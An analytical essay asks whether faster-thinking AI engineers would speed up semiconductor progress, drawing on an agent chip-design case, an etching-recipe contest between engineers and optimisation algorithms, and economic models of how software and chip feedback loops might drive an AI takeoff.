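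Correctness matters so much because a mistake means the chip has to be manufactured again. Krishna and colleagues say that a team of hundreds usually takes 18 to 36 months to design a leading-edge chip. Suppose the design takes 24 months, and manufacturing, packaging and testing on an existing process take another 5.5. If agents did the design in one month and the chip worked the first time, it would be ready in 6.5 months instead of 29.5, about 4.5 times as fast. If the first chips had a serious fault, a second attempt would bring the total to at least 12 months, and the speedup would fall to about 2.5 times. So agents could greatly speed up new products on existing processes, but only if their designs are nearly free of errors.

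Verkor's experience also suggests that faster thinking speeds up the work inside a design office. Its engineers found that human review of the agent's work had become the main bottleneck. They also had too few servers to test VerTQ on anything but short texts. The first limit is human thinking, as Yudkowsky would expect, and a company can remove the second by buying more computers.

### A contest between engineers and algorithms

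Opponents expect thinking to matter least in manufacturing, so evidence from there is more important for the debate. The best experiment comes from Lam Research, which sells to chipmakers. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people and algorithms had to spend on experiments to develop one step of a manufacturing process.

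The step was etching a deep, narrow hole into a layer of silicon dioxide with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Each recipe specified 11 settings, such as pressure, temperature and the flow of several gases. The hole had to meet six requirements, including its width at the top and how straight its sides were. Engineers in real laboratories usually test only about a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes, because each experiment costs more than a thousand dollars.

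The researchers held the contest in a simulated fab because real wafers would have been too expensive and too variable. Players submitted recipes in batches and received measurements and a picture of each hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of success.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They all progressed quickly at first, then slowed down as they struggled to meet all six requirements together. The experienced engineers spent about half as much as the beginners to make the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark for the algorithms.

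The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. The researchers ran three algorithms 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. They let one unsuccessful run continue to the end, and it cost $739,000. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* attributes the high cost to the algorithms exploring the whole range of possible recipes, most of which an engineer would know to avoid.

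The best results came when the expert began the work and then handed it over completely to an algorithm, along with all the data so far and a sensible range for each setting. If the handover came too early, the algorithm still usually did worse than the expert alone, and if it came too late, much of the money had already been spent on recipes that didn't help. When the handover was best timed, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, just under half of what the expert had spent working alone.

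This is direct evidence that better decisions can replace experiments. It counts against the strict version of Amdahl's law, in which every project needs a fixed number of tests. But the advantage came from knowing more or judging the data better. Computers without that knowledge needed far more experiments than people did. The contest also didn't count thinking time, so we can't tell whether an engineer with ten times as long to study each result would have chosen better recipes.

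Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. $10,000 paid for two rounds of experiments by the engineers, who tested about four recipes per batch, or five rounds by the algorithms, which tested one. At the engineers' average batch size, the expert's $105,000 would have paid for about 21 rounds. The combined method's $52,000 would have paid for between 10 and 26, depending on how much of it the algorithm spent. If each round takes weeks, the cheaper method could be slower. A company in a hurry would ask the algorithm for several recipes at a time, which might reduce the savings.

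The researchers tested one etching step in simulation, whereas a real process has hundreds of steps that can affect one another. They expect human experts to remain essential for the foreseeable future. Still, halving the cost of even one difficult step supports Yudkowsky's side more than you would expect from simply comparing thinking time with waiting time.

### Replacing wafers with simulations

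The simulated fab suggests how computing power might replace many more experiments. It took less than ten minutes to calculate the result of a recipe, and Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes to find out how hard the game was. The same tests on real wafers would have cost at least $35 million. If a simulation were as accurate as tests on real wafers, engineers could find the right recipe on a computer and use the fab only to confirm it.

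Simulations aren't yet good enough for that. The simulator in the contest reproduced the general pattern of real results, but chipmakers need nearly atomic accuracy. The researchers think engineers will keep needing new measurements close to the target, where small changes in several settings interact.

More detailed etching simulations, which follow individual particles, take several hours to several days each, according to *EPreNet*. It proposes a neural network that predicts the shape of the hole directly. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* describes a possible future in which engineers do most experiments virtually and run occasional wafers to check the model. If that happened, engineers could need far fewer learning cycles in the fab, and faster thinkers would gain much more. But this is a forecast, so it doesn't show how many wafers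 anyone has saved.

Chipmakers already depend on simulation in computational lithography, where they calculate how light will print a pattern so that they can correct it in advance. Google DeepMind says that the manufacturing company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster, but gives no exact figure. Substrate used the speedup to run much larger simulations, so we can't count it as time taken off the schedule, though it may well lead to better chips.

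### Do new generations arrive sooner?

TSMC began producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips in 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in 2025, and it plans to introduce the next process in 2028. The gaps between processes therefore grew from about two years to about three while AI tools were spreading. The price-performance of AI chips jumped with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but nobody has shown that AI tools were the reason.

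Without AI tools, the gaps might have been longer still. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* says that the complexity of chips grows by about 50% a year, while designers' productivity improves by only about 20%. To keep to the same schedule, companies have to increase their design effort by 25% a year. A tool that doubled productivity once would offset this growth for about three years, or roughly one generation. The benefit would be a more complex chip at the usual time, which is also what the former Intel engineer Jed expected his colleagues to produce with computers from the future.

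Factory capacity currently limits how many advanced chips companies can buy. Memory is also scarce, as Krishna and colleagues note. An agent that designs a chip in 80 hours doesn't increase factory capacity.

But better ideas can make a shortage less severe. The method behind VerTQ compresses the data a language model keeps about the text it has already processed to less than a quarter of its usual size. Building a new memory factory would have taken years. The Verkor team says Google's announcement of the method directly affected the share prices of the leading memory makers. The compression gives users more computation from the chips they have, but it doesn't improve memory chips or speed up Moore's law.

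### Why this doesn't settle the argument

AI has improved a great deal, but chip generations still take three years. This is fair evidence against anyone who expected today's tools to speed up Moore's law immediately. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of researchers who think ten times faster, and very weak evidence about the effect of those who think a million times faster.

One reason is that the effect so far should be too small to see. If a generation takes 36 months, thinking accounts for 30% of that time, and AI does a fifth of the thinking instantly, the generation would arrive about two months early. TSMC's schedule has varied by more than that without any help from AI. If all the engineers thought ten times faster, the same generation would arrive almost ten months early, which would be easy to see.

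Too little time has also passed for AI agents to have made chips improve faster. TSMC started work on its 5-nanometre process more than four years before production, so engineers made many of the decisions behind its current chips before capable AI agents existed. Verkor's agent designed its first processor in December 2025. Even if a chipmaker had started using such agents for an ordinary product that month, and they had halved an 18-month design schedule, the finished chips would not have arrived until early 2027.

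The delay can't explain the lack of a speedup forever. Designers should see the effects first, since they can use agents now and manufacture on existing processes. If agents regularly produce working designs within weeks, companies should be able to release new products more often by about 2028. Process development would speed up later, because TSMC would have to use AI from the early experiments onwards. But if AI did most of the thinking for two or three full process generations and each one still took three years, it would be very hard to argue that the engineers' speed had been limiting progress.

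## Does the answer change how fast AI could take off?

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could be fast even if chips kept improving slowly, because AIs might improve their own software on existing chips. But software research needs chips for experiments and for training new models, so slow chip improvement might still hold it back.

By 2013, Yudkowsky expected most of the gains in an intelligence explosion to come from better algorithms, not Moore's law. He used the same comparison with Fermi's reactor to describe three ways self-improvement could go. Here k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, just as k in a reactor is the average number of new neutrons per neutron.

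If k is well below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress dies out. Moore's law also ends, partly because faster chips achieve so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories. If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up the whole economy, which is roughly what Hanson expects. If k is far above 1 on short timescales, an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and improves "without the need to build new chip factories first".

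The sped-up engineers were therefore evidence about what thinking can achieve, not a forecast of hardware progress. This evidence is harder to use if physical steps take up much of chip development time. If thinking takes up 30% of an 18-month doubling, engineers need only 5.4 months of thought per doubling, so their thinking looks more productive than if it had taken all 18 months. But they also had the results of 12.6 months of tests and other physical work to think about, and we don't know what they would have achieved without those results.

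Yudkowsky warned against looking for a single law of growth in the historical record. He thought each curve describes the returns to a different kind of investment. By that reasoning, faster researchers might greatly speed up software progress even if faster engineers did little for chips, and a large speedup in chips wouldn't show that software would speed up too.

His objection to Kurzweil's graph still applies to AI forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, extends the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the trend continues, AI would be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. People thinking at ordinary speed have directed most of the work behind that trend, so it's a poor guide to the pace after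 AIs take over the research.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build its successors. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps make more of them.

The software and chip loops have very different delays. Companies can often use better software almost immediately, although a new model may first need a training run of three months or more. For chips, published times for design, wafer production and construction give a rough idea of the delay.

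| Loop | What has to happen before AI researchers benefit | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software, same model | Install the improvement | Almost none |
| Software, new model | Train the model | 3 months or more |
| Chip technology, existing process | Manufacture, package and test the new design | 5.5 months |
| Chip technology, new process | Develop the process and start production | 4–6 years |
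| Chip production | Build a fab and bring it to full output | 3–5 years |

Because of the years that manufacturing and construction take, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concentrates on software.

The chip loop looks stronger, though, when measured by returns to research effort. Hardware has doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. For software, the central estimates in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 doublings. In two of those areas, the plausible range extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

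These figures aren't directly comparable, because the one for chips counts all research spending, including equipment and experiments. The software estimates are meant to show what happens when only research labour grows and the stock of chips stays the same. A comparable figure for chips would be lower than five, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How much AI progress comes from better chips?

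*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of what has driven AI progress so far. One estimate is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing as it did a year earlier. The world's AI computing capacity also grows about 3.3-fold a year. Effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grows about tenfold a year.

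Epoch AI estimates that AI chips delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year from 2023 to 2025. Dividing the growth in capacity by this improvement leaves a factor of 2.2, which is the growth in spending. Because the three factors multiply, the table uses their logarithms to compare how much each contributes.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
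| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 48% |
| More spending on chips | 2.2 | 35% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 17% |
| All three | 9.9 | 100% |

If price-performance improved ten times as fast and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow about 2.6 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require the whole chip industry to speed up, including its factories and experiments. If only the engineers thought ten times faster, the published times for wafers and construction suggest new manufacturing processes would arrive 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast. If price-performance improvements sped up by the same factor, effective compute would grow only 5% to 26% faster.

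The second estimate may be too low, because much of the recent gain in price-performance came from chip design, which should benefit more from faster thinking. But other estimates put software progress as high as tenfold a year, which would reduce the share due to better chips to 11%.

Better chips would matter more if spending grew more slowly. If it stopped growing altogether, their share would rise from 17% to 27%. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition to new data centres already led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Companies also can't keep doubling their spending indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed what the economy could pay for.

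### Could software take off on today's chips?

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them academic economists, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the supply of chips and human researchers stayed the same. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In their model, the feedback loop has three steps:

1. A gain of one ECI point makes AI research more productive by some fraction x.
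2. A given percentage increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms more efficient by the same percentage, because both have grown about threefold a year.
3. A small fractional gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI score by about 6.5 times that fraction, so a 1% gain adds 0.065 points.

One point therefore leads to another 6.5x points. Progress accelerates on its own if 6.5x is more than one, so x must be at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

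The economists estimate that x has been at most about 9% since early 2025. Over that period, Anthropic's best generally available models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and that AI helps research as a whole less than it helps with engineering tasks. They also think x is rising.

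A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress from other sources. At 9%, each point leads to about 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 points. So if faster chip engineers gave AI researchers more computing power, the software loop would magnify the benefit, even though it couldn't sustain an acceleration on its own.

Another estimate in the paper depends on how companies split research spending between AI thinking and experiments. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. x is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. At the higher figure, x reaches 15% only if that share is at least half. At the lower figure, x would fall slightly short even if companies spent their whole research budget on running AI researchers.

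Companies don't publish this share. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and most of the rest into final training runs. But in July 2026 OpenAI said the share it used to run coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also assumes that companies divide their money efficiently and that thinking can replace experiments to some extent, as with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If thinking can't replace experiments, x will fall as the price of thinking falls and experiments become the bottleneck.

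### How delays slow the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses returns averaging about 1.4 to calculate how fast software could improve once AIs do all the research. Efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and the time needed to train new models.

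By the end, a doubling takes about two weeks, far less than a three-month training run. Whether training time slows progress depends on how much each new model can improve on the last. If a company trained a new model every three months and each brought at most one doubling, software could never improve more than 1.5 times as fast as today.

But each new model might include everything the AI researchers had discovered up to then. In that case, if the researchers get better only once every three months, the calculation puts the tenfold speedup after about 27 months instead of 17. It would actually take somewhat longer, because discoveries made during a training run couldn't be included until the next one. Three months between improvements isn't a firm minimum, though, because a company could improve an existing model without retraining it or use more efficient methods to shorten the run.

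The same method gives a much slower result for chips. Suppose returns are five, hardware initially doubles every two years, and a new generation arrives every three years. If better chips supply more of everything that research needs, including test wafers, then after six years hardware is improving about nine times as fast as it is today. The next generation would then have to be more than 200 times better than the last, but shrinking the planned spacing between transistors to 5 nanometres would increase density only 64-fold in total. If better chips supply only more thinking, which can't replace experiments, the pace soon levels off.

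A long delay doesn't necessarily stop a feedback loop, but it gives the software loop a large head start. A takeoff lasting one or two years would mostly use chips made with manufacturing processes that already existed when it began. Faster chip engineers could still design new chips for those processes.

### When better algorithms need more computing

The software loop could stall early if algorithms work well only with more computing power. Many estimates assume that AI capability is C = A × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and his co-authors think the historical evidence clearly contradicts this formula, because progress in algorithms has favoured large models. One study they cite found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold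 for small ones.

To show what this could mean, they give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Better algorithms now help only as long as A is below T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then doubles its computing, raising T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. Fast AI researchers could run out of useful software improvements and then have to wait for hardware. How long they waited would depend on how quickly the industry could make more and better chips.

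The real relationship probably lies somewhere between the two formulas, which also affects the estimates of returns. Researchers made those estimates while computing power was growing very fast. Some of the progress they credited to algorithms may have depended on that growth. If so, returns would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Greenblatt and his critic disagreed about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to stay useful. If they do, more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. However, researchers can already partly predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, and they might get better at it.

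Amdahl's law applies to software too. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the computing, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Overall efficiency can then at most double. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs. They think this is likely to produce spurts of progress that end when the harder parts limit further gains.

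In a July 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists list shortages of computing power, data and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 22 researchers argue that automation could have a large effect because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This argument has the same weakness as Greenblatt's SlowCorp argument. AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how they divide time and money between thinking and experiments.

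### From software back to chips

If software did take off, the original thought experiment would become a practical question, because a huge number of AI researchers could suddenly work on chips. By one rough estimate, OpenAI's existing computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, if AIs as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's systems. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

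Most of the gain would be in the number of researchers rather than their thinking speed, so it would mainly speed up the parts of chip development that can be done in parallel, such as checking designs or simulating thousands of recipes. But all 20 million researchers would still have to share the same test wafers.

AIs might also be less useful in a fab than on a computer. They are likely to improve first at software, where they can quickly test whether a change helped. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter for the economy, and consider it plausible that the narrow ones will accelerate first. An AI that was superhuman at improving algorithms wouldn't necessarily be superhuman at process development, which depends on experiments with real wafers.

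The 22 researchers acknowledge that even AIs that were better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and companies would have to set up supply chains for special materials. They also suggest that AI could get around part of this problem by speeding up robotics and so automating chip production. But people would first have to build the robots and install them in fabs, so the benefit would probably come late in a fast takeoff.

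Money could speed up chip production sooner. More capable AI earns more, and its developers can spend the income on more chips, which let them train still better AI. In the economists' model, this feedback makes acceleration easier to achieve. If the software loop supplies 0.6 of a point for every point gained, the loops that run through income, computing and data need to supply only another 0.4 for progress to accelerate. The economists haven't yet estimated whether those loops supply that much, and they leave hardware research for later work. Their condition for acceleration also leaves out the time needed to build factories, so it can show whether progress would accelerate but not how soon.

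A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues models software and hardware research together. According to the summary in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. So a software takeoff that stalled for lack of computing power might restart once better chips arrived. The pause could last a few months if new designs for existing fabs were enough, but several years if better chips required new fabs or a new manufacturing process.

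*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026), a paper on how to measure AI improvement, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a sequence of systems that keep getting better at improving their successors. Yudkowsky's engineers, who run on the chips they design, might not meet that standard, because if they only got faster, each doubling would still take them at least as much work as before.
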